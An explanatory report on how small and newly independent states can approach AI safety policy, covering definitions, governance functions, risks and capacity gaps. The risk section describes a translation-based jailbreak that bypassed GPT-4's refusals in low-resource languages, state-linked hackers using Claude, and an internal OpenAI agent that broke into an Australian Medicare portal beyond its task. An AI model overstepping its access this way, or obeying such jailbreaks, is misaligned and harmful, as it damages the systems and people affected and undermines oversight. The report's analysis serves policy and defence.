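# Small and New States in AI Safety Policy

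## What is a small state, and what does AI safety policy ask of its government?

AI safety policy consists of the laws, guidelines, tests and international agreements that governments use to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Most writing about it concerns the few places where companies build the most capable systems, especially the United States and China. Small states build almost none of these systems. Their ministries, banks and phone users rely on AI from foreign companies, and fraudsters abroad can use AI against them as easily as against anyone else. Their governments therefore need some kind of policy but have few officials and little money to make one.

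### Who counts as small

The most common threshold for a small state is a population of 1.5 million. The World Bank's *Small States and Small States Forum Members* (2024) lists 40 countries below it, from Nauru and Tuvalu, with roughly ten thousand people each, to Estonia and Timor-Leste, with about 1.4 million each. The Bank's Small States Forum also includes ten larger countries that face similar problems: Bahrain, Botswana, Equatorial Guinea, Gabon, The Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Jamaica, Lesotho, Namibia and Qatar. According to its *Small States Update* (2025), the Bank now writes "small states" in lower case for all 50, so its newer figures may include Jamaica where older ones did not. Luxembourg, Monaco, Andorra and Liechtenstein have far fewer than 1.5 million people each but are on neither list.

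The Commonwealth, an association of 56 countries with mostly British colonial pasts, uses the same cut-off of 1.5 million people but makes exceptions. It counts 33 of its members as small, a figure also given in the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Stronger Together* (2026). McDougall's *Samoa Diary Three* (2024) names five exceptions: Jamaica, Botswana, Lesotho and Namibia, which have between two and three million people each, and Papua New Guinea, which has more than ten million. There are probably seven, because McDougall's 33 also include Gabon and The Gambia, and the World Bank puts both above 1.5 million. The Commonwealth's *Member countries* describes all 33 as having 1.5 million people or fewer, which cannot be right. The Commonwealth does not class Singapore, a member with just over six million people, as small.

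Singapore instead founded and chairs the group with the loosest definition, the Forum of Small States (FOSS), which has met informally at the United Nations since 1992. A country may join if it has ten million people or fewer. Shanmugam, then Singapore's foreign minister, said in his *Introductory Remarks* (2012) that the group would never ask a member to leave. FOSS has 108 members, well over half of the UN's 193, according to *Small States* by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They include Nauru, Sweden and Switzerland, as well as Zambia, which now has about 20 million people.

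The UN defines small island developing states (SIDS) by their vulnerability and sets no population limit. The United Nations' *Small Island Developing States* lists 39 states, plus 18 territories that are associate members of UN regional commissions. Two of the 39, the Cook Islands and Niue, govern themselves in association with New Zealand and do not belong to the UN. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, therefore counts 37 UN members and 20 others in *Who are the SIDS*. All the SIDS together have about 65 million people, slightly under one percent of the world's population, according to the United Nations' *About Small Island Developing States*. The list has no agreed criteria. *Constructing a criteria-based classification for Small Island Developing States* points out that Guinea-Bissau, Guyana and Suriname are not islands, that Cuba and Papua New Guinea are not small, and that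 UN members have shown little political interest in agreeing on a definition.

These lists have practical effects. Singapore, for instance, offers one package of technical assistance to FOSS members and another to SIDS, and it also gives SIDS officials priority for places on some of its other courses. The table shows which lists each of six relevant states is on.

| Category | Cut-off | Members | Timor-Leste | Montenegro | Kosovo | South Sudan | Singapore | Estonia |
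|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank small states | 1.5 million | 40 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Small States Forum (World Bank) | 1.5 million, with ten exceptions | 50 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Commonwealth small states | 1.5 million, with exceptions | 33 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Forum of Small States (UN) | 10 million on joining | 108 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
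| SIDS | None | 39, of which 37 in the UN | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |

### The new states

Four states have become independent since the mid-1990s and won recognition from more than half of the UN's members, if we count Serbia as the continuation of its union with Montenegro rather than as a new state.

Timor-Leste, on the eastern half of an island between Indonesia and Australia, became independent in May 2002 after an Indonesian occupation and a period of UN administration. It had 1,418,517 people in 2025, according to *Population, Total for Democratic Republic of Timor-Leste*, a World Bank series republished in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The population grew by about 18,000 in the series' last year. At that pace, Timor-Leste will pass 1.5 million around 2030 and drop off the World Bank's list of 40 small states, though crossing that threshold won't change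 what its government can do. The Bank has already taken Bahrain off the list after revising its population estimates, but Bahrain kept its place in the Small States Forum.

Montenegro left its union with Serbia in June 2006 and joined the UN the same month. It has about 620,000 people, and nobody disputes its statehood.

Kosovo's statehood is contested. It declared independence from Serbia in February 2008, but Serbia, Russia and China do not recognise it. Kosovo remains outside the UN because Russia and China can veto new members. At the end of 2025 about 110 UN members recognised it. Kosovo's count is 120 and Serbia's is 84, partly because they disagree about which governments have withdrawn recognition. *The First Final Results from the Census of Population, Households, and Housing* (Office of the Prime Minister of Kosovo, 2024) reports 1,602,515 residents. That is just over the World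 Bank's population limit for small states, but fewer than in several of the ten countries for which the Bank makes an exception.

South Sudan separated from Sudan in July 2011 and joined the UN within days. It is new but not small, with 12.2 million people in 2025 according to FRED's *Population, Total for the Republic of South Sudan*. This makes it a useful comparison, because a small population cannot explain its difficulties. Neither Kosovo nor South Sudan belongs to any grouping in the table, so they benefit from those groupings' work on AI indirectly or not at all.

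### Small is not the same as weak

Population is a poor guide to what a government can do about AI. The clearest evidence from Southeast Asia is in *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a study by the Brookings Institution and the non-profit AI Safety Asia based on six roundtables and desk research up to mid-2025. By then, Singapore had adopted rules on generative AI and set up both a governance research centre and a government body for AI policy. The Global Index on Responsible AI for 2024 ranked it 11th in the world. Myanmar, which has more than 50 million people and is in a civil war, was in the bottom 15 percent, along with Laos. The index scores commitments to responsible AI, with a focus on human rights, so it measures stated policy more than the ability to notice a faulty system. Still, Singapore ranked far above Myanmar despite having a much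 smaller population.

Wealth does not determine whether a state has published a national AI strategy either. Brunei is rich, but in mid-2025 it had not published one, and neither had Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar or Timor-Leste.

Estonia is small by every population test above and had to rebuild its institutions after it left the Soviet Union in 1991. The *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, compiled with Rwanda for the digital branch of FOSS, reports that Estonia is on its third national AI strategy and trains a tenth of its public employees each year. But Estonia's economy ministry writes in the same playbook that small states often lack high-performance computing and advanced research. A capable small state can run and regulate AI well, but it will still depend on others for the most powerful models. South Sudan has eight or nine times Estonia's population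 but far less state capacity. Less than half of its people can get to a health facility, according to the *South Sudan* country page of UNFPA, the UN's population agency.

### Four terms that people confuse

AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through malfunction, misuse or people losing control of a system. AI security means protecting a country's people and networks from attacks that use AI, and protecting AI systems from attackers. It is a safety problem if a hospital's diagnostic program misses tumours because its makers trained it on a different population. An attacker who breaks in and alters the program's results creates a security problem, which also becomes a safety problem once patients are harmed.

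AI ethics, which many governments call "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI, concerns fairness, transparency and rights, including cases where nobody is seriously harmed. "Trust and safety" is internet platforms' name for the departments that deal with scams, harassment, child abuse material and other bad conduct by users. A fake video of a president promoting an investment scheme is a trust and safety matter for the platform that hosts it and a misuse matter for the company whose model produced it.

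The boundaries of AI safety are not firm. Chua and colleagues describe it as a contested idea and define it as preventing *unintended* harm. That definition fits poorly with fraud, where the harm is intended. They also include fairness and accountability in safety, which leaves little that belongs only to ethics. For their own purposes, they use a definition based on "institutional readiness, risk management, and developmental goals".

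AI laboratories and development agencies use the word "safety" differently. A laboratory's safety team mostly studies whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen or break into a network, whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, and whether its operators can reliably stop it. Much of this work concerns what Chua and colleagues class as catastrophic risks, which are improbable but enormous, up to the collapse of civilisation. Development agencies spend more of their time on what Chua and colleagues call societal risks, such as lost jobs and disinformation, and on whether a country has the laws and skills to cope. The IMDA playbook's passage on governance and safety is about sharing principles, frameworks and tools so that people can trust AI enough to use it.

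The split most likely exists because each organisation uses "safety" to mean the part it can do something about. A laboratory can change its model but has no say over a ministry in Dili, Timor-Leste's capital, while a development agency can train that ministry's staff but usually cannot inspect the model's inner workings. Both kinds of work are useful, and neither replaces the other. A minister who signs a "safety" agreement with a laboratory and a "safety" project with a donor may well end up with two programmes that have little in common. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Tetum, one of Timor-Leste's official languages, a review of the country's readiness will not reveal it, and a laboratory's test report will not show that the country has nobody to take a complaint about it.

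The laboratories' sense of the word matters most for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models count as frontier changes quickly. Chua and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 might have counted in 2022 but was commonplace by the time they wrote. Some governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test such models and advise on their risks. Britain opened the first in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, so even specialists' terms are still changing.

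### Six jobs for a government

A government's work on AI safety consists of six jobs, whatever the work is called. Suppose a social affairs ministry buys a foreign AI system to decide which households receive a cash benefit.

| Job | In the case of the benefits system | Body that usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a risk | See that refusals have jumped in one district | Digital ministry or data protection authority; for attacks, a computer emergency response team (CERT), the unit that detects cyberattacks and coordinates the response |
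| Make rules | Require an official to review every refusal | Parliament for laws; a ministry or regulator for guidelines |
| Check a system before use | Run it on old cases, in the local language, before signing the contract | Procurement office or government IT agency; for frontier models, an AI safety institute |
| Respond to an incident | Switch it off, pay people by hand, find the fault | The ministry that runs it, with the CERT and police if someone attacked it |
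| Compensate people who are harmed | Repay the families that the system wrongly refused | Courts, an ombudsman or a consumer authority |
| Negotiate abroad | Press for rules that make suppliers share their test results | Foreign ministry and UN mission, with the digital ministry |

Most of these bodies are not specific to AI. Only testing frontier models requires an institution that few countries have ever had. An old small state with working courts and a decent procurement office therefore already has much of what it needs, while a new state is still building its courts, regulators and procurement offices.

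Governments can make rules through hard law, which is legally binding, like the European Union's AI Act, or soft law, which consists of guides, principles and declarations that states or companies agree to follow without any legal obligation. Chua and colleagues found Southeast Asian governments willing to adopt voluntary guides but reluctant to pass broad binding laws. This is reasonable for a government with few lawyers, because a guide is quick to write, easy to copy from abroad and easy to revise. The drawback is that soft law makes compensation harder to obtain. A family that loses its benefit can rarely sue anyone for ignoring a guideline, so the courts have little to apply unless an older law on administration or consumer protection covers the case.

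Some AI policies that governments announce do none of the six jobs. Chua and colleagues exclude subsidies for AI developers from their definition of safety governance because they consider any benefit to safety indirect. They also observe that Southeast Asian governments tend to include AI in plans for the digital economy, where safety is secondary.

In a small administration, the same few people often do several of the jobs. Even in Singapore, which has far more resources than most states, the IMDA describes itself as economic developer, regulator and "social leveller" at once. Combining jobs saves staff, and the people who write the rules know the systems. But an agency may then have to decide whether to switch off a system it recommended buying. The playbook's list of contributors gives a rough idea of how much governments differ in how they divide these jobs. New Zealand's entry names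 two government departments and an independent watchdog, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, while Timor-Leste's names only TIC TIMOR, the government's information technology agency.

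## Which AI risks reach a state that builds no AI, and which should it tackle first?

AI can harm a state that builds none in at least six ways. Criminals and foreign spies can use it to break into the state's networks, and fraudsters and propagandists can use it to deceive its people. Ministries can buy AI systems they cannot inspect. Models may behave less safely in the state's languages than in English. A foreign company or government may switch off a service the state relies on. Developers anywhere could lose control of a powerful system whose actions reach across borders. The evidence for these dangers is very uneven. Cyberattacks have already paralysed small governments, though none of those attacks is known to have used AI. The worst forms of loss of control have never happened.

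### Cyberattacks on thin defences

Costa Rica, Vanuatu and Tonga show how much a small government can lose to a cyberattack. In April 2022 the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry with ransomware, which scrambles files until the victim pays. Tax and customs systems went down, other public bodies came under attack, and in May the new president declared a national emergency. In November 2022 an attack disabled the government network of Vanuatu, which has about 300,000 people. Officials worked for weeks with private email accounts and pen and paper. In June 2025 ransomware hit Tonga's national health information system, and Australia sent specialists to help.

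AI probably had little to do with these attacks. Those on Costa Rica and Vanuatu came before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody has publicly linked AI to the one on Tonga. Without AI, Conti attacked more than 1,000 victims and collected over $150 million before it collapsed, according to *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a weekly digest by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. So the three cases are evidence of weak defences more than of a new kind of attacker.

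The evidence that AI makes attacks easier comes from elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The model did most of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Two months later the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was about to make hackers far more capable and called for urgent action, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026). The law firm Mishcon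 de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) adds that AI has already made intrusions more efficient.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first organisations to use Mythos for defence found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and fixing them. Small states are exposed to these flaws because they run the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, but they differ from other users in how fast they install fixes. A fix protects only those who install it, and it also helps attackers work out where the flaw was. A ministry that takes six months to update its servers may be in more danger during those months than it was before anyone found the flaw.

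Many weaknesses are much more ordinary. Fiji was still planning a 24-hour cyber defence centre in November 2026. *Fiji plans 24-hour cyber defence centre* (Rabonu, 2026) cites a UN Capital Development Fund study in which fewer than two-thirds of Fijians used virus protection and nearly half reused passwords. Attackers can exploit reused passwords without Mythos, by trying a stolen password on a second account.

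The damage may also spread further in a small economy. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, International Monetary Fund head Georgieva (2026) warns that a major attack on payments or access to deposits could undermine confidence well beyond the institution attacked. In a country with only a few banks, an attack on one gives customers of the others more reason to worry.

### Fraud and false information

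AI makes convincing lies easier to produce. The best-documented case is Outsider Enterprise, a China-based business that sold AI-assisted kits for stealing passwords and card details. According to ASPI's digest, the FBI disrupted it in June 2026 and linked it to over a million fraudulent web addresses, 3.8 million stolen card records and losses of about $1.9 billion. Google's lawsuit against the group alleges that it used Google's Gemini model to build hundreds of fake company and government websites. These scams targeted Americans, but criminals can use the same methods to impersonate Timor-Leste's tax office.

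Small states receive many warnings about AI-enabled harm, but there are hardly any counts of how often it happens. Ganivatu (2026), in *Fiji urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI-driven threats rise*, reports that criminals who threaten Fiji increasingly use AI. Baron Waqa, who heads the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political body, told police ministers in October 2026 that cybercrime and online scams were established security threats. PINA's *Forum SG Waqa warns cybercrime is an established Pacific security threat* (2026) records no mention of AI in his speech. He would find it hard to say how much of the problem AI causes, because victims seldom know whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

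The harm from AI-enabled scams and misinformation is likely to grow in small island developing states (SIDS). In *Building Digital Foundations in Small Island Digital States 2.0*, a brief for the UN Development Programme (UNDP), Narayan (2026) reports that 67 percent of people in SIDS used the internet in 2023, about twice the share in 2014, but only 41 percent did in the Pacific. Millions of people there will therefore go online for the first time when such scams and fast-spreading false stories are already common, often in places with nobody to complain to. Narayan also cites research in Fiji, Tonga, Solomon Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia which found that misinformation and online abuse of women discourage people from using digital services at all. Small languages used to offer some protection, because people could spot a foreign scammer's bad Tetum, but that protection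 will shrink as models learn to write these languages better.

### Opaque systems and untested languages

A government can also bring AI risks into its country by buying AI systems. The clearest warning comes from the Netherlands. From 2013, its tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims officials should check, and a foreign nationality raised a claimant's risk score. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many of them to repay large sums. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only part of the problem, since harsh rules and inflexible officials did much of the damage. Even in a rich country with strong courts, journalists, lawyers and members of parliament took years to expose what had happened.

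A small state has fewer people to fill those roles. Narayan finds that in many small island developing states, a few vendors have an outsized role and governments can become locked in to them. The ministry's only expert on a system may work for the company that sold it. No one has a good count of the people harmed by faulty AI in small states. The lack of a count is little reassurance, because the shortage of auditors and journalists that lets faults persist also keeps them out of the statistics.

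Models may also refuse dangerous requests less reliably in some languages, because most of the examples used to train refusals are in English and a few other widely written languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach tested this in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They ran 520 harmful English requests through machine translation, put them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. GPT-4 gave harmful help with about one percent of the requests in English, but with 79 percent when an attacker could try each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani.

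The 79 percent figure is a poor guide to current models, because GPT-4 is long obsolete and the figure counts a request as successful if any of the four languages worked. A more recent test suggests that the problem persists in some form. In an exercise led by Singapore, a network of government AI safety institutes put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the type of harm. The reliability of automated grading also varied by language, so a developer that uses one model to grade another's answers may overlook failures.

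Neither test covered Tetum. The 2025 exercise included Swahili and Telugu, but each of those has tens of millions of speakers, many times the population of Timor-Leste. A criminal anywhere could use Tetum to get round a model's refusals, which endangers everyone about equally. But a Timorese parent who asks a medical chatbot about a child's fever in Tetum risks getting a confident wrong answer, and we can learn little about that risk from tests of refusals. The experts whom Chua and colleagues consulted expected generic models trained on Western data to serve Timor-Leste poorly, but they gave no error rates. Before signing a contract, a health ministry could cheaply get a rough error rate by having two nurses write a hundred questions in Tetum and mark the answers.

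### A service that can vanish

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable had been public for two days. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide. ASPI reports that American officials feared users could bypass Fable's safeguards and gain hacking abilities like those of Mythos. It adds that Washington reportedly planned no exemptions, even for its closest allies. The US government later lifted the restrictions (Winter-Levy 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

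This episode shows that a foreign government can withdraw an advanced model overnight. It is weaker evidence of how much damage a withdrawal can do, since hardly anyone could have built an essential service on Fable in two days. A ministry that had run its benefits office on such a model for two years would be much worse off, particularly if it had laid off the staff who used to do the work by hand.

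Much of the advice that followed suits small states poorly. Winter-Levy recommends that countries find a position in the AI supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. That may work for a country that makes specialised chip equipment, but Vanuatu has nothing comparable. ASPI's analyst suggests stronger domestic capabilities and a wider range of partners. The second is more realistic. Comparable American and Chinese models existed in June 2026, so a government with its data in a portable form could have switched to one of them. The same precautions also help when commercial failure, an unpaid bill or a broken undersea cable interrupts a service.

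### When a frontier system acts on its own

Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. Many AI researchers worry about an extreme form that could kill people on every continent, and having no AI companies would not protect a country from it. Small incidents have already happened, and one closely resembles what a small state might face.

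Early on 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. It lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI, it got the server to carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records.

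| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs Medicare see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw |
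| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber authorities |

The last of these steps came 92 days after the breach, and OpenAI did not write to anyone in Australia until day 83. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His government set up a taskforce, which is also considering whether anyone committed a crime.

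A country with a CERT of three or four people would be unwise to rely on its own monitoring to detect such an event. The Australian agency has a round-the-clock security centre, yet the timeline shows no sign that anyone there had noticed the breach before the email arrived. A few odd requests from an agent to a public website are hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic.

A message from the developer is more likely, but it may be read late or not at all. In Australia the email waited a day and a half in an inbox that staff checked daily. In a small ministry, the published address may belong to someone who left two years ago, or staff may mistake the message for a scam. The country might instead hear from a hosting company, a neighbouring country's CERT or a journalist, none of whom is obliged to notify it promptly.

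Legal reporting deadlines might not help either. Cyprus, which is small by the World Bank's test, requires an early warning of a cyber incident within six hours and a fuller notice within 72, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026). Such rules usually apply to the organisation that suffers the incident, which cannot report what it hasn't noticed. Only a law that bound the company whose agent broke in could have shortened the 83 days.

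The question is practical because Australia was far from alone. OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *OpenAI advarer myndigheder om hændelser med AI-agenter* (2026) reports that they included several governments, public authorities and universities. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) describes a review of roughly 50 petabytes of data that could take months. In October, OpenAI disclosed two more incidents that it rated critical, months after they happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Governments with websites should probably check their old inboxes for warnings they missed.

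### Who gets advanced AI for defence

The models that help attackers can also help defenders find flaws first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos for this purpose. It began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic announced about 150 more in over 15 countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of those countries, citing the Financial Times. The smallest is New Zealand, with just over five million people. None of the 14 is on the World Bank's list of small states, though TechCrunch's list may well be incomplete.

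Anthropic chose organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. It estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that measure no very small state could qualify on its own, and even all the small island developing states together, with about 65 million people, would fall short. This is a sensible way to reduce total harm, but systems that only a small state uses, such as its land registry or benefits database, come last.

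Small states do benefit indirectly, because many of the new partners maintain software that governments worldwide rely on. When a partner fixes a flaw, computers in Dili get the fix once somebody installs the update. Anthropic has said it wants to extend the programme much further. In the meantime it sells a tool that scans code with its public models, but the tool is most useful to organisations that write their own software, and small governments write little.

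Access also depends on the US government. The June order cut off foreign users of Mythos less than two weeks after Anthropic announced the expansion. Leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, then discussed, without small states present, a framework that would give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that middle powers are stronger when they work together on these threats, and this must apply even more to countries with a hundredth of their staff.

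However, help with installing updates would probably do a very small state more good than direct access, at least for the next year or two, so it isn't obvious that access should be its main demand. Mythos produces lists of flaws, and a four-person CERT that received 500 flaws would have to check each one and find somebody to fix it.

### Should foundations come first?

At a roundtable on Timor-Leste that Chua and colleagues held in March 2025, experts said the country should teach basic digital skills, pass sound privacy and cybersecurity laws and strengthen trust in its institutions before taking on complex AI governance. Few Timorese understood risks such as misinformation and biased algorithms, and specialists in AI, security and data were scarce. The government also has other urgent needs to pay for. By one UNDP estimate, which counts health, education and living standards, 48.3 percent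 of the population is poor, compared with about four percent in Indonesia.

Narayan reaches a similar view of SIDS in general from 21 readiness assessments and the opinions of about 15 experts. He treats trusted digital identity, data that agencies can share and skilled institutions as preconditions for adopting AI responsibly. This informed judgement deserves weight, but neither study compares countries that built these foundations first with countries that did not. The 21 assessments date from 2020 to 2025, so some are older than ChatGPT, and none covers Timor-Leste.

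The argument also has a gap, because Narayan's preconditions concern *adopting* AI. A government can delay buying an AI system until it has a privacy law, but it cannot make a fraudster wait. "Foundations first" is therefore good advice for the government's own purchases but much weaker advice for dealing with AI that others buy.

The rival view gives priority to the worst outcomes because of their scale. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a Center for AI Safety statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If the signatories are right, people in Timor-Leste are in as much danger as people in California, though they had no part in creating it and cannot opt out. Chua and colleagues themselves recommend that Southeast Asian states cooperate on catastrophic risks and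 that national governments address the risks of frontier AI.

No state can opt out of the risk of human extinction from AI, but that doesn't determine how a small state should use its staff. Timor-Leste cannot inspect a laboratory or slow down a training run. A week of its best security officer's time would do almost nothing to prevent extinction, but might well save the payroll system. The better reason to give extinction risk early attention is diplomacy, where a small state has a vote and can combine it with others. That takes a few weeks of a diplomat's time each year and doesn't take technical staff away from their work.

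Timing is another reason not to work strictly in sequence. School curricula and new laws take years, while in June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Foundations are also never finished, and they guarantee little. Australia has privacy law, a national cyber coordinator and an AI safety institute, yet it learned of the Medicare breach from an email to a tip-off address. But an official with no training will not recognise such an email.

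The two camps can largely agree on measures that serve both aims, and incident contacts and backups are the usual suggestions. This approach works better for some dangers than for others.

| Danger | What a well-staffed incident contact adds | What backups and a manual procedure add | What they leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Earlier warnings from abroad | A shorter outage | Stolen data stays stolen |
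| Fraud and false information | Someone for banks and platforms to call | Almost nothing | Most victims never report |
| Opaque public systems | A place to send complaints | Payments continue while experts look for the fault | Somebody must notice the fault |
| Unsafe answers in a local language | Reports from users | A human to ask instead | Harm done before the first report |
| Withdrawal of a service | Little | The service continues, more slowly | The cost of keeping trained staff |
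| Loss of control abroad | News of limited incidents such as the Medicare breach | Recovery from limited incidents | Prevention of a global catastrophe |

In the Australian case, a better contact could have shortened the last nine days but not the first 83. Backups that the attackers could not reach, and that staff had practised restoring, would have shortened the outages in Costa Rica, Vanuatu and Tonga. Neither measure would do much against an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody could stop. For those, a small state's best domestic preparation is its ordinary disaster plan, which many island governments already maintain for cyclones.

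A government with only two or three people to spare should therefore start with a staffed contact address that foreign CERTs and AI companies know about, prompt updates, and tested backups. These measures are cheap, work whether or not an attacker uses AI, and can be in place within months without a new law. The government should keep a manual procedure for any public service it hands to AI, and test the system in the local language before paying for it. Work on privacy law and digital education should proceed at the same time, because both are slow and everything else eventually depends on them. Meanwhile, the foreign ministry can press for a rule requiring AI companies to notify any country whose systems their agents enter, which would help a tiny CERT more than anything it could buy.

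## What capacity do small states lack, and how is it measured?

Small states lack specialists above all. Many are also short of laws, data, computing power, money, coordination and diplomats, but they need skilled people to make use of any of these. Several organisations now assess how ready governments are for AI. These assessments are much more useful for identifying the countries furthest behind than for judging whether a government would cope if an AI system failed outside working hours.

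### Ten people in three countries

Some of the work of overseeing AI grows with the population, because more people make more claims and complaints, but much of it doesn't. Somebody has to read the supplier's test report and draft the liability clause whether a system serves eleven thousand people or sixty million. Staffing a single phone line around the clock takes about five people in any country, since a week has 168 hours and most people work about 40.

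The costs in the table are invented for illustration. Each country sets up a ten-person AI oversight unit at $50,000 per post, or $500,000 a year. The three countries are, in order, about the size of Tuvalu, Timor-Leste and Italy.

| Population | Staff per 100,000 people | Yearly cost per person | Staff time at the largest country's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 90.9 | $45 | About three hours a year |
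| 1.4 million | 0.71 | 36 cents | About one day a week |
| 60 million | 0.017 | Less than one cent | Ten full-time staff |

ITU's *Feasibility Study on AI adoption in Small Island Developing States (SIDS)* (2025) puts Tuvalu's yearly output at $60 million, so the unit would cost about 0.8 percent of that. Ten people is also a modest number, since the same study lists 19 kinds of specialist that a national AI programme needs, from data engineers and cloud architects to lawyers and trainers. Hiring one of each would take about one in every 590 Tuvaluans.

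The illustration somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Tuvalu runs fewer systems than Italy and could combine several jobs in one post. But even a three-person unit would give Tuvalu about 1,600 times as many staff per inhabitant as the largest country in the table. Fixed costs don't explain everything either, as the contrast between South Sudan and Estonia shows.

### Staff and law

Many data protection or digital regulators in small island developing states (SIDS) have only one to five specialists, according to *The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox* (Shareef, 2026), a set of slides for an ITU conference by a former minister of state of the Maldives. The slides give no source for this figure, though they credit a nearby one on data quality to UNESCO. Shareef's later article, *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, says that data protection authorities have one to five *technical*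 staff, compared with hundreds in Europe. It also cites no source, and it drops the qualifier "many".

For the underlying research, Shareef reviewed 14 national strategies and consulted practitioners in the Maldives, Tonga and Papua New Guinea. Strategies seldom give headcounts, so the figure probably comes from those conversations or from his own career. It is a plausible estimate by an experienced official, but it should not be quoted as a count. A researcher could get an actual count by sending a few dozen emails.

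Thin staffing also occurs in larger states. *Understanding the Challenges Data* (Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson, 2022) describes data protection regulators around the world that work with small budgets and skeleton staff. Small states may have more trouble keeping people. Narayan notes that Samoa, Jamaica, Micronesia, Haiti, Cabo Verde, Grenada and Fiji are among the 20 countries with the highest scores on an index of brain drain. In the Dominican Republic, officials said that government-trained staff often left for companies or international organisations that paid more, so donors can train people for a ministry and then hire them away from it.

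Legal gaps are harder to count, because a country may have a law but nobody to enforce it. More than sixty countries enacted or proposed data protection laws between 2018 and 2022, according to Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson, but many of the new regulators depend on the ministries they are supposed to regulate. Shareef writes that small states quietly ignore their own rules on keeping data in the country because enforcing them would shut services down. Narayan reports that Dominica, Grenada, Saint Lucia and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines are still planning their national cybersecurity incident response teams.

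*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2024 UN survey which found that very few countries regulate the responsible use of AI in public administration. Because most states lack such rules, a missing AI law is weaker evidence of a small state's incapacity than a missing privacy law.

### Data, computing power and money

An AI system that decides who receives a benefit needs accurate records of who lives where and who has died. Narayan finds that many SIDS still keep these records on paper, and that ministries often hold duplicates in incompatible formats. According to Shareef's slides, 71.2 percent of SIDS have problems with data quality for AI. UNU-EGOV, the United Nations University's institute for digital government, also puts the figure at over 70 percent.

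The figure of 71.2 percent is less precise than its decimal point suggests. There are currently 39 SIDS, and no whole number of them comes to 71.2 percent. The smallest group that could produce the figure is 52, with 37 in difficulty. The percentage must therefore refer to a longer list that includes territories, or to something other than countries, such as survey answers. It supports the claim that poor data is common, but it can't be used to compare islands.

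Computing power is the most dramatic shortage and, for safety, probably the least important. Shareef puts the training of a large general-purpose model at 10²³ to 10²⁴ calculations. A single high-end AI chip that sustained 400 trillion calculations a second would need roughly eight to eighty years to finish. No very small state will train such a model domestically, but it doesn't need to do so for safety work. To check whether a benefits system wrongly refuses people, an official needs old case files, a laptop and access to the system.

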